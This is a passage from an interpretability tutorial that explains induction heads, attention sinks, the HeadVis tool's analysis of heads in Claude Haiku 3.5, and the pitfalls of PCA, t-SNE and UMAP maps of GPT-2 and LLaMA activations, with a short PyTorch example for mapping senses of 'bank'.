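Previous-token heads like this one matter because induction heads depend on them. If the model has read "The cat sat on the mat." and then sees "The cat" again, the induction head promotes "sat on the mat" as the continuation. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) uses almost the same example.

*Towards Uncovering How Large Language Model Works* (2024) explains that this takes two heads in different layers. The earlier head attends from each token to the previous one and adds information about the previous token to the residual stream, so the state at the first " sat" records that " cat" came before it. At the second " cat", the induction head's query matches the key at the first " sat", which therefore gets most of the attention weight. The head's OV circuit then copies " sat" and raises its logit.

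| Current token, second time round | Earlier head attends to | Induction head attends to | Token whose logit rises |
|---|---|---|---|
| " cat" | " The", just before | the first " sat" | " sat" |
| " sat" | " cat", just before | the first " on" | " on" |
| " on" | " sat", just before | the first " the" | " the" |

The table shows an ideal case. In the matrix, the induction head's column of targets forms a diagonal stripe six positions back, because the sentence repeats after seven tokens. (The second " The" begins with a space and the first does not, so a strictly literal head would find no match there.)

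The induction head's plot shows that " cat" attends to " sat" but not why. That depends on what another head wrote at " sat" in an earlier layer. In GPT-2 small, counting layers from 0, the previous-token head just described is in layer 4 and the head that scored highest on repeated random tokens is in layer 5, so the first could supply the information the second needs. The two plots are consistent with this explanation but don't prove it.

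The first time the sentence appears, the induction head has nothing to match. Its attention weights must still add up to one, and most of the weight usually goes to the first token.

### What the weights leave out

The effect of a weight depends on the vector it multiplies. The head's output from earlier can be rewritten as

output at t = Σ_s A(t, s) f(x_s), where f(x_s) = W_O v_s.

The vector f(x_s) is what the head would add to the stream if it attended only to position s. An attention plot shows neither the content of this vector nor its length. If a head gives two tokens weights of 0.8 and 0.1, and their vectors have lengths of 0.1 and 4, their contributions have lengths of 0.08 and 0.4. The first token looks eight times as important in the plot, but its contribution is a fifth as long.

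Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020) showed in *Attention is Not Only a Weight* that real models do something similar. They studied BERT, an older model that reads text in both directions, on 992 passages from Wikipedia. Earlier researchers had noticed that BERT's heads put a lot of weight on the marker that separates two passages. When Kobayashi and colleagues plotted the length of A × f instead of A alone, the marker's contribution was small. Its vector tended to be shorter when its weight was larger, with a rank correlation of −0.69.

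For most other tokens the correlation was close to zero (−0.06), and vector lengths typically varied by about 22% around a head's average. The plain weights are therefore misleading mostly for a few kinds of token, such as markers and punctuation. Very common words also tend to have short vectors. Plotting the length of A × f takes little extra work and corrects for these differences, but the length doesn't show what the head copied.

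### Why so much attention rests on the first token

Vig and Belinkov found that, across their Wikipedia sentences, an average of 57% of GPT-2 small's attention goes to the first token, and in some heads over 97% does. They excluded the first token from their analysis because they considered it uninformative. Researchers now call such a token an attention sink.

Sinks are more common in larger models of the same family. In *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) found that the average weight on the first token was above 0.8 in 46% of the heads in Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, 73% with 70 billion and 78% with 405 billion. A random head in a large model will probably show one bright column and little else.

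A head in the first layer of Gemma 7B, an open Google model, shows the usual reason heads attend to the start-of-text marker. This head attends sharply to the previous token when that token is an apostrophe, and otherwise attends to the marker. In the example that Barbero and colleagues plot, the marker has the shortest value vector and the apostrophe has the longest. Softmax makes the attention weights sum to one, so the head can't attend to nothing, but attending to the marker adds almost nothing to the stream.

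The first position suits this role because every later token can attend to it and its state hardly varies between prompts. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, put nearly every vocabulary entry in first position in seven Llama and Qwen models, and at least 98% of these entries produced the same kind of extreme activations in a few coordinates. Normalisation then turns these states into nearly identical vectors, so a head can learn one fixed direction for its default.

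Researchers disagree about why training produces so many sinks. Barbero and colleagues think sinks limit how much information the layers mix between tokens. When they changed one word of a prompt for Gemma 7B, the change spread much further through the model's states without the start-of-text marker. Sun and colleagues regard a sink as a makeshift gate on a head's output. They trained models with 7 billion parameters and gave each head a built-in gate that scales its output depending on the current state. The share of heads with a sink fell from 46% to 6.4%, and the models predicted text as well as those without the gates.

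These explanations are compatible, but the findings on text length are harder to reconcile. In Barbero and colleagues' small models, sinks were nearly absent after training on 128-token texts and became common with longer ones. Sun and colleagues found roughly the same share of sinks for maximum lengths between 256 and 4,096 tokens. The share fell to between 1% and 13% when they trained only on predictions far into a text, and they conclude that sinks mainly help with short-range prediction. Neither group's result refutes the other's, because their models were very different in size and they varied different aspects of training.

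A sink in an attention plot doesn't always mean that the head is idle. *Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a sink with a long value vector can dominate a head's output at many positions. An idle head can also lack a sink if it spreads its attention over several tokens that all have short value vectors.

In *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs*, Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared twelve ways of scoring heads to find inactive ones in 14 models. They set the outputs of the lowest-activity heads to zero and measured the models' accuracy on multiple-choice questions. On average, they could switch off more than 12% of heads at once and lose less than one percentage point of accuracy. For eight of the models, the best way to identify inactive heads was by the length of a head's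 output vector relative to others in its layer. Scoring heads by their attention to the first token missed inactive heads amounting to more than 7% of all heads.

The bright column also makes everything else in a plot hard to see. The remedy is to hide the column but leave the token in the prompt. When Barbero and colleagues removed the start-of-text marker from the input of a small model that had always seen one in training, the sink vanished but the loss rose from 2.69 to 7.56, so a plot made that way would show a model that was working badly.

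### From one prompt to a whole corpus

In all the views so far, the researcher picks a prompt and sees what a head does with it. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, May 2026) presents an Anthropic tool that starts from a head and searches a large corpus for text on which that head is active. *AttentionViz* (2023) had already combined queries and keys from many texts in one map. The HeadVis tool adds several ways to work out what the head responds to.

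The user starts with a scatter plot with one dot per head. Each axis and the colour can show the head's layer or a measured property. One such property is the induction score, the average attention weight on the pairs of tokens that literal copying would connect. This is the same quantity that the test on random tokens measures, but computed on ordinary text. Heads with extreme values are good candidates for a closer look.

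Neuronpedia hosts HeadVis for 37 models and more than 36,000 heads, so a newcomer can look at attention heads without running a model. In *HeadVis, plus NLA Contributions and more SAEs*, Lin and Chanin (2026) sorted the 192 heads of a small Qwen model by induction score. In a passage that repeats the species name "Glenea anticepunctata", one of the top heads attends from each piece of the name to whatever followed that piece the last time it appeared.

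The next step is to read example passages, which HeadVis groups by how strongly the head attends in them. It colours each token by its largest attention weight, and hovering over a token shows where that weight goes. The user can also colour tokens by the attention they receive. The public code, Anthropic's *headvis*, ignores the first row and column of each pattern when it computes these maxima, so that attention to the sink doesn't colour tokens in every passage.

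Examples that look different may come from the same behaviour of the head. As a quick check, HeadVis takes the pairs of tokens for which the head's output (the A × f that Kobayashi and colleagues measured) is longest. It collects their queries, keys and outputs, and plots each set along its first few principal components. Separate clusters suggest that the head has more than one behaviour. Luger and colleagues use these plots only to find hypotheses, because the directions with the most variation need not be the ones that affect attention.

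The last step breaks a single attention score down into features. The states at two positions are approximately sums of feature directions d_i, with strengths a_i, so the score is approximately a sum over pairs of features:

q_t · k_s ≈ Σ_i Σ_j a_i(t) a_j(s) × (W_Q d_i · W_K d_j).

QK attribution splits a head's attention score into terms, one for each pairing of a feature at the current token with a feature at the earlier one. Each term measures how much the pair raises or lowers the score. The method builds on one from *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025). OV attribution similarly breaks down the head's output, pairing features at the attended token with features the head writes at the current one. Both need a trained dictionary of features, and the one for Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5 has 10 million.

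QK attribution explains a score before softmax, but the final attention weight also depends on the scores of all other positions. A head could attend to one kind of token when it is present and to another kind otherwise, by scoring the first kind higher. Luger and colleagues acknowledge that they would miss such a rule because they look at one pair of tokens at a time.

### Four heads in Claude Haiku 3.5

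Luger and colleagues first study an induction head that works on rhymes. In one poem it attends strongly from "gleam" to the line break after "dream", although "gleam" hasn't occurred before. QK attribution pairs a feature for an "-ea" sound at the end of a line with a feature for a line break after an "ee" sound. OV attribution pairs "this token is a line break" with "say a line break". The head therefore copies like a literal induction head but matches more loosely. Other heads match words across languages, or "aunt" with "uncle". The induction score can miss such heads because it counts only exact repeats.

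Their second head comes from earlier work on how the model tracks line width. It attends from one line break to the previous one and helps to compute the number of characters in between. On ordinary text, they found that it also attends between the pieces of long words, such as from "ability" to "interpret" in "interpretability". It does the same with the years from 1000 to 1999, which the tokeniser splits in two, so in 1776 it attends from "776" to "1".

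The queries, keys and outputs each form separate clusters for the three behaviours. The researchers coloured the dots by fixed rules about the tokens, independently of the components, so the colours couldn't create the clusters. The separate outputs are better evidence than the separate keys, because one would expect tokens as different as a line break and the digit 1 to have different keys. Splitting the head into three heads that together reproduce it would be a stronger test, but nobody has done that yet.

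When the researchers kept the prompt fixed and tried one year after another, the head's strong attention stopped after 1986. The examples and the attributions had both suggested that the head handles every year from 1000 to 1999.

The third head was already known for selecting answers to multiple-choice questions. But none of its strongest examples in the corpus is a multiple-choice question, and its queries, keys and outputs do not separate into clusters. QK attribution was more useful. On quiz questions, sentiment labels and dialogue, it showed key-side features for "this is the relevant content" interacting with query-side features for "about to produce that content". The head then copies whatever it attends to.

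The features differ between these settings and are nearly at right angles in the residual stream, but the head's key matrix maps them close together. Luger and colleagues therefore lean towards the view that the head has a single, general behaviour. They aren't fully convinced, because they checked only a handful of examples and can't yet describe the behaviour precisely enough to test it.

Their last head mostly attends between places, people and teams, but the pairings are odd. It attends to the basketball player Jason Kidd from "Knicks" and not from "Nets", the team he is best known for. From "Madrid" it attends to Messi over Modrić, although of the two only Modrić played for Real Madrid. The researchers guessed that the head suppresses attention between things that belong together.

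To test this, they wrote 185 sentences that list five cities and claim that all are in one country, when one is foreign. In 98% of the sentences, the country's name attended more to the foreign city than to any of the others. If the head's attention did not depend on where the cities are, the figure would be about 20%.

Comparing the head's query and key vectors shows how this happens. Their cosine similarity ranges from −1 for opposite directions to 1 for identical ones. With averages subtracted, a country's query had a mean similarity of −0.47 with the keys of its own cities and +0.01 with those of other cities. In the residual stream, a country and its own cities are slightly similar (+0.17), so the head's matrices reverse the sign of the similarity.

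This is strong evidence for the mechanism, but many of the head's examples from the corpus don't fit it. In one, "Ivory" (from "Ivory Coast") attends to "a" in "we've had a real laugh", with a weight of 0.87. QK attribution found a feature for Zambia at "a". An earlier head had attended from "a" to "chikumbuso", the name of a Zambian nonprofit, and had written Zambian features at "a". As with induction, the pattern makes sense only once one knows what another head wrote.

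When the researchers replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the weight on "a" dropped from 0.87 to 0.08. With "Lusaka", Zambia's capital, it dropped to 0.10. The median for the other 51 African countries was 0.27, so most of the drop isn't specific to Zambia. This is expected, because the passage was displayed for its unusually high weight. The difference between 0.27 and 0.08 still supports suppression, but it is much smaller than the full drop.

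### How far four heads support the lesson

Luger and colleagues conclude from these cases and earlier work that what a head does on ordinary text rarely matches what one would infer from a narrow task.

Only the line-width head and the answer-selection head test this directly, because earlier researchers had described each of them on a narrow task. Both support it. The line-width head does several unrelated things. The answer-selection head probably does one general thing, and the original task was a special case of it, so the original description was correct but too narrow.

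The rhyme head provides little evidence for the lesson, because nobody had first described it on a narrow task. The head that suppresses related places does support the lesson, although it was studied in the opposite order. It was first found in the corpus, and tests on the city sentences then isolated a mechanism that explains only part of what the head does in the corpus.

Two or three heads from one model aren't enough to justify the word "rarely". The researchers also chose these heads as good illustrations, and they picked the line-width head because its behaviours separate so cleanly. A fair estimate of frequency would need a random sample of heads that already have published descriptions, each checked on ordinary text. Some independent support comes from an experiment by Guo and colleagues on Llama 2, cited by Sandoval-Segura and colleagues, in which the effect of removing a head depended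 on whether the text came from Wikipedia or GitHub.

The practical advice is easier to defend than the general claim, because reading a head's corpus examples before naming it takes only minutes. But corpus examples aren't sufficient either. They didn't reveal the cut-off at 1986 or make the behaviour with cities clear, and in both cases the researchers needed prompts that varied one thing at a time.

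### Reading weights as causes

The argument over attention as explanation is mostly about whether a large weight on a word means that the model's output depends on that word. In *Attention is not Explanation* (2019), Jain and Wallace showed that text classifiers often give nearly the same prediction with very different attention weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter replied that year that weights constructed for one input may not be ones a trained model would ever produce, and that whether attention counts as an explanation depends largely on what one expects of an explanation.

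The sceptics were right that attention weights don't reliably show what causes a model's prediction. A large weight can multiply a tiny vector and so contribute little, as with BERT's separator marker. Kobayashi and colleagues note that earlier researchers could change the weights on that marker without affecting BERT's predictions. Even a large contribution may not affect the prediction if later layers don't use it or another head supplies the same information.

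Attention patterns are still useful because they suggest which heads to test. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports such a test on models that had to predict made-up token sequences. Setting the output of every induction head to zero reduced models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters to chance performance and made a 3-billion-parameter model much less accurate. Removing the same number of other heads, chosen at random, had little effect. In *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, Kadem and Zheng (2026) describe this move from viewing heads to intervening on them as a paradigm shift.

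Vig gave GPT-2 small the sentence "The doctor asked the nurse a question", followed by "She" or "He". The model's continuations implied that "She" was the nurse and "He" was the doctor. He found a head in which "She" attends strongly to "nurse" and "He" attends more to "doctor", and suggests that this may be a source of gender bias in the model. The attention pattern alone doesn't establish this. One would have to disable the head and see whether the continuations change.

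## Maps of activation space and how they differ from maps of embeddings

A map of activation space shows thousands of vectors at once, each as a dot on a plane, whereas lens grids and attention patterns mostly show one prompt at a time. HeadVis's plots of a head's queries, keys and outputs are small activation maps. Activation maps look like the embedding maps people use to browse songs, documents or words, but much of what makes an embedding map easy to read doesn't carry over to activations.

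### What an embedding map shows

An embedding map has one dot for each item in a collection, and each item's vector is fixed. *Embedding Projector* (Smilkov, Reif and colleagues, 2016) describes a Google web application for drawing such maps. In one example, an engineer has built an embedding of songs and wants to check that the neighbours of "Stairway to Heaven" include "Whole Lotta Love" and not "Let It Go".

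The colleagues interviewed for the tool's design wanted to inspect a point's nearest neighbours, find large clusters, and find meaningful directions. Clicking on a point therefore lists its neighbours and their distances. To define a direction, the user types two search terms. The tool averages the points that match each term and uses the difference between the averages as an axis. *Embedding Atlas* (2025) presents a newer tool of the same kind and demonstrates it on 196,630 wine reviews.

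Nearness on these maps usually suggests similarity, because most embeddings are trained to put similar items close together. *sense2vec* (2015) lists the terms closest to "bank" in one set of word vectors as "banks" (cosine similarity 0.72), "banking" (0.67), "hsbc" (0.60) and "citibank" (0.59), none of which relates to rivers. *Quasi-Orthogonality and Polysemy* (2025) models a word's fixed vector as roughly an average over its senses, weighted by how often each sense occurs. If most of the training text is about finance, the single dot for "bank" ends up among the financial words.

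### "Bank" in two sentences

Suppose GPT-2 small processes "He walked to the river bank" and "He wrote to the central bank". Both sentences have six tokens and end in " bank". The model looks up the same embedding for " bank" both times and adds the same position vector, so the two vectors are identical before the first layer. The first attention layer then draws on " river" in one sentence and " central" in the other, so the vectors can differ after that.

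An embedding map has one dot for " bank", while the residual stream alone has 13 states for it each time it appears, and each head and MLP adds its own outputs. Someone drawing an activation map has to choose which of these vectors to include.

| | Embedding map | Activation map |
|---|---|---|
| One dot stands for | A vocabulary entry or a whole text | One token in one text, at one layer and one component |
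| " bank" in the two sentences | The same dot | Two dots for each layer and component on the map |
| What can put two dots close together | Mostly similar meaning or use | The same token, position, layer, context or expected next word |
| What happens to the vector | Another program usually compares it with other vectors | Later layers compute with it |

The last row is the most important difference. A search engine ranks documents by distance, so the distance between two embeddings directly determines what the user sees. No layer of a transformer computes the distance between " bank" in one text and " bank" in another. Each layer multiplies the current vector by its own matrices, which respond strongly to some directions and hardly at all to others. If two states differ by 20 units along directions that later layers ignore and by 1 unit along a direction that decides between "loan" and "fishing",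 a map will show the 20 units. (Projecting the states onto one chosen direction avoids this, but the researcher has to know the direction first.)

Jorgensen (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling the Activations of Language Models*, objects to treating the vector at " bank" as a representation of the word in context, since the model eventually uses it to predict the next token. He cites Voita and colleagues, who found that as depth increases in GPT-1, the states contain less information about the input token and more about the output. When they plotted the states with t-SNE (explained below), different input tokens formed separate clusters in early layers, and these clusters merged in later layers.

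### Which layer separates the senses

Which layer puts the two occurrences of "bank" furthest apart depends on what counts as far, since nearness means different things at different layers. Ethayarajh (2019) found in *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* that two random words in GPT-2 have an average cosine similarity of about 0.6 in layers 2 to 8 and close to 1 in the last layer. The states all point in roughly the same direction, so a high similarity between two occurrences of "bank" may be no higher than the similarity between any two words.

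Ethayarajh therefore subtracts a baseline for each layer:

adjusted similarity = average similarity between uses of one word − average similarity between random words.

If the uses of a word have a similarity of 0.95 and random words have 0.99, the uses are further apart than random words. Measured against this baseline, a word's vectors vary more with context in higher layers, and most of all in GPT-2's last layer. Words such as "the" and "of" vary more than most, although they don't have many senses, so a wide spread of dots for one word is not evidence that the model distinguishes several meanings.

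Scott, Pat and Liesaputra (2026), in *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs*, report a different pattern in GPT-2 small, a Llama model and a Qwen model. The vectors for two senses are furthest apart in the middle layers and move partly back together in late layers, while the predictions made from them diverge most at the end. Scott and colleagues measured plain cosine distance without a baseline, so at least part of the late convergence in GPT-2 could come from all vectors becoming more alike. That can't fully explain the convergence in every model, because Ma and colleagues (2025), whom they cite, corrected for this effect and still saw the separation in Llama and Qwen models rise and then fall back.

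Some of the sentences they measured also put the clue to a word's meaning after the word, so a model that reads from left to right can't use it when computing that word's vector. In "The bank of the river was muddy" and "I need to go to the bank to deposit money", for example, "river" and "deposit" both come after "bank". "Bank" is also the second word in one sentence and the seventh in the other, so part of the distance between its two vectors may reflect position rather than meaning.

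A map of only the last layer can hide a distinction that the model uses. For this reason, the software described in *Technical Manual for a Toolkit for Measuring Contextual Individuation* (2026) draws a panel for every layer.

### PCA, t-SNE and UMAP

Plotting a state from GPT-2 small requires reducing its 768 coordinates to two. Three methods are common, and each loses different information.

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction v₁ along which the vectors vary most, then the direction v₂ at right angles to it that captures most of the remaining variation. With μ as the average vector, the position of a dot is

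(v₁ · (x − μ), v₂ · (x − μ)).

A PCA map is a flat projection of the data. It can show two points as closer than they are but never further apart, so a large gap on the map is real, while two overlapping dots may be far apart along one of the other 766 directions. The share of the total variance that the two axes capture indicates how much the map leaves out. PCA also gives the same result each time. *Embedding Comparator* (2019) describes a tool that uses PCA by default for that reason and because it distorts the overall layout less.

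PCA finds the directions in which activations vary most, which may not be the ones the researcher cares about. If token position accounts for most of the variance, the first two components will show position.

t-SNE gives up on the overall layout and tries to keep close neighbours together. It turns distances into similarities, p_ij for each pair of vectors in the full space and q_ij for the same pair on the plot, and moves the dots to make this sum small:

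KL(P‖Q) = Σ p_ij log(p_ij / q_ij).

A pair with a large p_ij and a small q_ij adds a lot to the sum, so the method avoids drawing close neighbours far apart. As Jorgensen explains, the penalty for the opposite error is much weaker, so two vectors that are far apart can end up side by side if that helps to place other points. Distances between clusters often mean nothing. The result also depends on the starting layout and on perplexity, a setting that roughly controls how many neighbours count.

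UMAP builds a graph connecting each vector to its nearest neighbours, then looks for a flat layout that preserves the graph. The user chooses the number of neighbours and how tightly dots may pack together. Researchers disagree about how much better UMAP is than t-SNE. Ning, Rangaraju and Kuo chose it in *Visualizing LLM Latent Space Geometry Through Dimensionality Reduction* (2025) because they think it preserves large-scale relationships better, while Jorgensen considers its drawbacks similar to those of t-SNE. Ning and colleagues switch to PCA to see geometric shapes, because UMAP doesn't preserve them.

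| Method | What it keeps best | What a reader can take from the plot |
|---|---|---|
| PCA | The directions of greatest variation | A large gap is real, but a small gap may hide a large one |
| t-SNE | Close neighbours | Which dots may belong together, but not how far apart the groups are |
| UMAP | Close neighbours, and perhaps more of the overall layout | The same as for t-SNE, after checking that several runs agree |

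### Six vectors from every block

The work by Ning and colleagues, which the machine-learning conference ICLR also published as a blog post in 2026, is a good example of mapping a whole model. They recorded vectors at six points in every layer, which they call a block: the normalised inputs to the attention part and the MLP, the outputs of both, and the residual stream after adding each output.

The texts came from PG-19, a collection of books written before 1919. GPT-2 processed 128 passages of 1,024 tokens, and LLaMA-7B processed 64 passages of 2,048 tokens. Ning and colleagues call their GPT-2 model GPT-2 Large, with 774 million parameters, but they number its blocks from 0 to 11. GPT-2 Large has 36 blocks and GPT-2 Small has 12, so it isn't clear which one they used.

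For LLaMA's 32 blocks, six vectors per block come to 25 million vectors, or about 103 billion numbers. Before plotting, each LLaMA vector was reduced from 4,096 coordinates to 512 with PCA. The PCA was fitted without subtracting the average, to keep the origin in place. Jorgensen found that the states of every GPT-2 model are off-centre at every layer, so without centring, the first axis can point mostly towards the average vector, which shows little about how tokens differ.

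#### The first token's enormous vector

In both models, the vectors at the first position of a text are far longer than the rest. Ning and colleagues tested this by giving the models each vocabulary entry on its own as the first token. In LLaMA, the great majority of entries produced a very long vector, not only the start-of-text marker used in training. The length rises sharply after a few blocks and falls again near the final block.

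These are the same tokens that serve as attention sinks. Sun and colleagues say the extreme coordinates behind them are often several orders of magnitude larger than normal ones. *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (2026) reports one test on Pythia-410M, a small open model, in which the largest coordinate was 17,536, at the first token in layer 8. In a version of the model with gates on the attention output, the largest was 378. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) traces the jump in size to a single layer.

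One such vector can make a map unreadable. Suppose a sample has 999 vectors with a length of 60 and one with a length of 3,000. The long vector contributes 9 million to the sum of squared lengths, and the others together contribute about 3.6 million, so PCA's first axis will mainly describe that one token. The plot then shows one dot far away and all the others crowded together.

The usual remedies are to leave out the first position or to divide every vector by its own length. Ning and colleagues use both, in different plots. Dividing by length also helps with the other positions, because their vectors grow gradually from block to block and the late blocks would otherwise dominate. *ICA Lens* (2026) found a similar benefit from normalising with a method that searches for directions in which activations have an unusual distribution. On a million vectors from each layer of GPT-2 small, the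 fit passed a strict stability test in 2 of 12 layers with raw vectors and in 8 with normalised ones.

Discarding a vector's length loses little, since each layer normalises the vector before using it. But length affects how easily later layers can change the vector's direction, because adding the same output turns a long vector less than a short one.

#### Attention outputs and MLP outputs

Ning and colleagues found that attention outputs and MLP outputs occupy different regions of the map across the middle blocks of both models, which is the result they consider new. They left out the early and late blocks, using blocks 2 to 8 of GPT-2 and 6 to 27 of LLaMA, and they admit these limits are somewhat arbitrary.

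The PCA version of this map makes the separation look larger than it is, because each dot is an average over all the passages at one position and one component. Averaging 128 passages shrinks the random variation between them by a factor of about 11 but leaves any constant difference between components unchanged. The UMAP version is better evidence because each dot is a single vector. Fitting UMAP on 100,000 randomly chosen vectors and then placing another 500,000 on the map showed the same two regions.

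The separation seems real in these two models, but it doesn't show what the components do. A different constant offset in each component's output could produce it. If attention and MLP outputs are on the same map, the most visible pattern may be which component a vector came from, so answering a question about the text requires mapping one component at a time.

UMAP involves randomness, and a reviewer asked whether the picture was stable. In the appendix to the version on ICLR Blogposts, Ning and colleagues report that the two regions appeared in every run, but that in some runs on LLaMA a few distant dots squeezed all the others into a small area. They looked for the distant dots in 15 of the 64 passages and found them in two. In one passage, the only outlier among 90,068 vectors was the MLP output of block 20 at the full stop after "Russian Pancakes" in a recipe. The other passage had 137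 outliers, all from the attention part of block 19 and nearly all at vertical bar characters.

The map placed the full stop and the vertical bars almost on top of each other, but in the full space the full stop and one of the bars were nearly at right angles, with a cosine similarity of only about 0.08. A reader who trusted the map would have concluded that the model treats the two alike. The mismatch was not caused by vectors of near-zero length, whose direction could be arbitrary. The researchers spent a day adjusting UMAP's settings but did not get rid of the outliers.

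#### The shape made by position

Averaging the residual stream over passages and middle blocks to isolate the effect of position leaves one vector per position. When six principal components of these vectors are plotted in all 15 pairs, GPT-2's positions form a smooth, winding curve in each plot, as expected if its learned position vectors lie on a kind of helix. Cai and colleagues, whom Jorgensen cites, saw a related shape in single states from GPT-2 small, a "swiss roll" with early positions near the centre.

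LLaMA rotates the queries and keys inside each head by an amount that depends on position, instead of using position vectors. Its map still has a long tail of early positions that leads into a dense cloud of later ones, though only in the first few components. Ning and colleagues can't tell whether the rotation causes this or the attention outputs become more alike as each token has more earlier tokens to attend to.

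Both shapes can mislead anyone mapping a word across texts. If " bank" comes early in most of the river sentences and late in most of the finance sentences, the map may separate the two groups even if the model hasn't distinguished the senses. Curved shapes can also be worth studying in themselves. The interpretability group CompInterp released an interactive viewer for them on Qwen 3.5 in May 2026.

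### Queries and keys on one map

Nearness has a clearer meaning on the maps in *AttentionViz*, a tool built by Yeh and colleagues, because it represents something the model computes. An attention head compares vectors across positions by taking the dot product of a query and a key. *AttentionViz* plots a single head's queries and keys on one map, in different colours, so that a query should lie close to the keys it attends to.

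A large dot product doesn't automatically mean a small distance, and in many heads the queries and keys form two separate clouds. The tool brings them together with two changes that leave the attention pattern untouched. It can add the same vector v to every key, because

q · (k_s + v) = q · k_s + q · v,

and the extra term is the same for every source position s, so softmax cancels it out. It can also multiply all queries by a number c and divide all keys by c, since the dot product stays the same. Yeh and colleagues choose v so that the two clouds have the same centre, and c so that distance tracks the dot product as closely as possible. On average across heads, the rank correlation between the two was then −0.94 for BERT and −0.79 for GPT-2, where −1 would be perfect. The map is therefore noticeably less reliable for GPT-2.

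The opening screen shows a small map for each of the 144 heads, built from 200 sentences. The maps of some BERT heads are spirals, with token positions running from the outside in. The attention patterns of one of these heads confirmed that it attends to the next token. Small, tight clumps in a map are also a sign that the head attends by position. Heads attend more to content when their maps group words with related meanings. Scanning these maps is much faster than reading 144 attention patterns for each of 200 sentences.

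The maps leave out several things that determine attention. Dots from different sentences can be neighbours, although no head attends across separate texts. In GPT-2, a query may also lie next to the key of a later token, which the causal mask prevents it from attending to. The maps also omit the value vectors, so they can't show what a head copies. One researcher interviewed by Yeh and colleagues admired the spirals but asked how to know whether to trust them, given how much t-SNE and UMAP distort. The tool addresses this concern reasonably well by letting the user click from a dot to the attention pattern of its sentence.

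### Listing neighbours instead of drawing them

A researcher can find activations similar to a particular one without a map. A program can compare its vector with stored vectors from a large corpus and list the closest ones with their surrounding text. The program measures distances in the full space, so the results have no projection artefacts.

*exBERT* (2019) describes a tool that does this for BERT. When the user selects a token, the tool searches an annotated corpus by cosine similarity and shows the best matches with charts of their grammatical labels. It can also search by the output of selected attention heads. *BERT as a Teacher* (2020) gives an example with "bank". For "he went to a bank to get more money", the six nearest uses in the corpus were all about financial banks. For "she swam close to the bank of the river", they were all about riverbanks or canals.

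BERT uses the words on both sides of a token, but GPT-2 uses only the words before it, so the same search in GPT-2 could not use "of the river". The layer also matters more in GPT-2. If Voita and colleagues' results for GPT-1 carry over, early layers will mostly return other copies of " bank", and late layers will return tokens after which the model predicts a similar next word, whatever the tokens themselves mean. Running the search at an early, a middle and a late layer is an easy way to find out what kind of similarity places tokens near each other at each layer.

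Neighbour lists are still less useful when all vectors point in much the same direction, because the top matches may be hardly closer than random tokens. Subtracting the average vector first helps, as does printing the similarity of a few random tokens beside the matches. Cai and colleagues, as described by Jorgensen, found that GPT-2 small's states form two large clusters, and that subtracting each cluster's own average reduced the typical similarity between tokens to about zero in most layers.

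### Making a map of "bank"

A sensible map starts from a question that a reader can answer by looking at dots, such as whether a middle layer of GPT-2 small separates riverbanks from financial banks. The texts should differ in the sense of "bank" and in as little else as possible. They could be a few hundred sentences, half for each sense, that all stop at " bank". The clue to the sense has to come before that word, and the word should appear at the same range of positions for both senses.

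The following lines use the model loaded earlier. They take the state at the last token after the sixth layer, remove its length and compute the two axes:

```python
import torch
torch.set_grad_enabled(False)

texts = ["He walked to the river bank",
         "He wrote to the central bank"]      # in practice, hundreds
name = "blocks.5.hook_out"

X = torch.stack([model.run_with_cache(t)[1][name][0, -1] for t in texts])
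X = X / X.norm(dim=1, keepdim=True)           # keep direction, drop length
mean = X.mean(dim=0)
axes = torch.linalg.svd(X - mean, full_matrices=False).Vh[:2]
xy = (X - mean) @ axes.T                      # reuse mean and axes for new texts
```

Two plots can be compared if they use the same mean and axes. If the program fits PCA afresh for each set of texts, the axes change, and a dot may move only for that reason. Fixed axes also help test what the map shows. In the two sentences above, the token before " bank" differs as well as the sense, and an early head may have just copied that token. The researcher can fit the axes on sentences with "river" and "central", then add sentences with other clues, such as "muddy" and "savings". If the new dots fall near the earlier dots for the same sense, the map shows more than the previous word.

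The axes should stay fixed only within one layer, since directions can change their meaning between layers. Each layer needs its own panel.

The next step is to colour the same dots by each known variable, including position, the previous token, sentence length, the source of the text and the model's top prediction. If position explains the clusters as well as sense does, the map can't show which of the two they reflect. Clusters that match none of the known variables are the most interesting result, and reading the texts in each is the quickest way to find what they have in common.

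A control shows how much separation to expect from unimportant differences. Scott and colleagues compared ambiguous words with words such as "cat" in "The cat chased the mouse" and "The mouse chased the cat", where the position and grammatical role change but the meaning doesn't. The state before the first layer is another control, because the two senses of an ambiguous word should overlap there once position is balanced. If they don't, there is a mistake in the texts or the code. *ICA Lens* compares its directions with random ones, which shows whether a pattern would appear along any direction.

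In a small sample, two senses of a word can separate on a map by chance. With four sentences for each sense, randomly assigned labels would separate perfectly along the first axis in 2 of 70 cases, or 2.9%. Someone who tries all six capture points in each of GPT-2 small's 12 blocks looks at 72 maps and should expect about two perfect separations by luck. Shuffling the labels and repeating the whole search many times shows how often chance produces a map as good as the best one.

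### When a map helps and when it misleads

Maps are most useful early, when a researcher has many texts and doesn't know what distinguishes them. They can show that a dataset contains two kinds of prompt, or that a few strange tokens are distorting an average. They are less useful for explaining one answer to one prompt, for which a lens grid is usually more informative.

*VisBERT* (2020) presents a tool for mapping a single prompt. It draws one dot for each token of a question and its source passage, with a slider to choose the layer. In a late layer of one example, the question's tokens cluster with those of the supporting fact, the irrelevant text forms another cluster, and the predicted answer is separate from both. The map suggests how the model sorts the passage, but it would look much the same if the model didn't use these groups to find the answer.

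Maps of word senses can mislead badly in the other direction. *Visualizing and Measuring the Geometry of BERT* (2019) describes a tool that maps 1,000 uses of a word with UMAP, and the word's senses generally form clear clusters. *A Comparative Study of Transformers on Word Sense Disambiguation* (2021) used t-SNE to compare uses of "bank" in nine models and found that GPT-2 hardly separated them. A classifier using GPT-2's vectors also did little better than always guessing the most common sense. The study concludes that GPT-2's training objective hardly takes multiple meanings into account.

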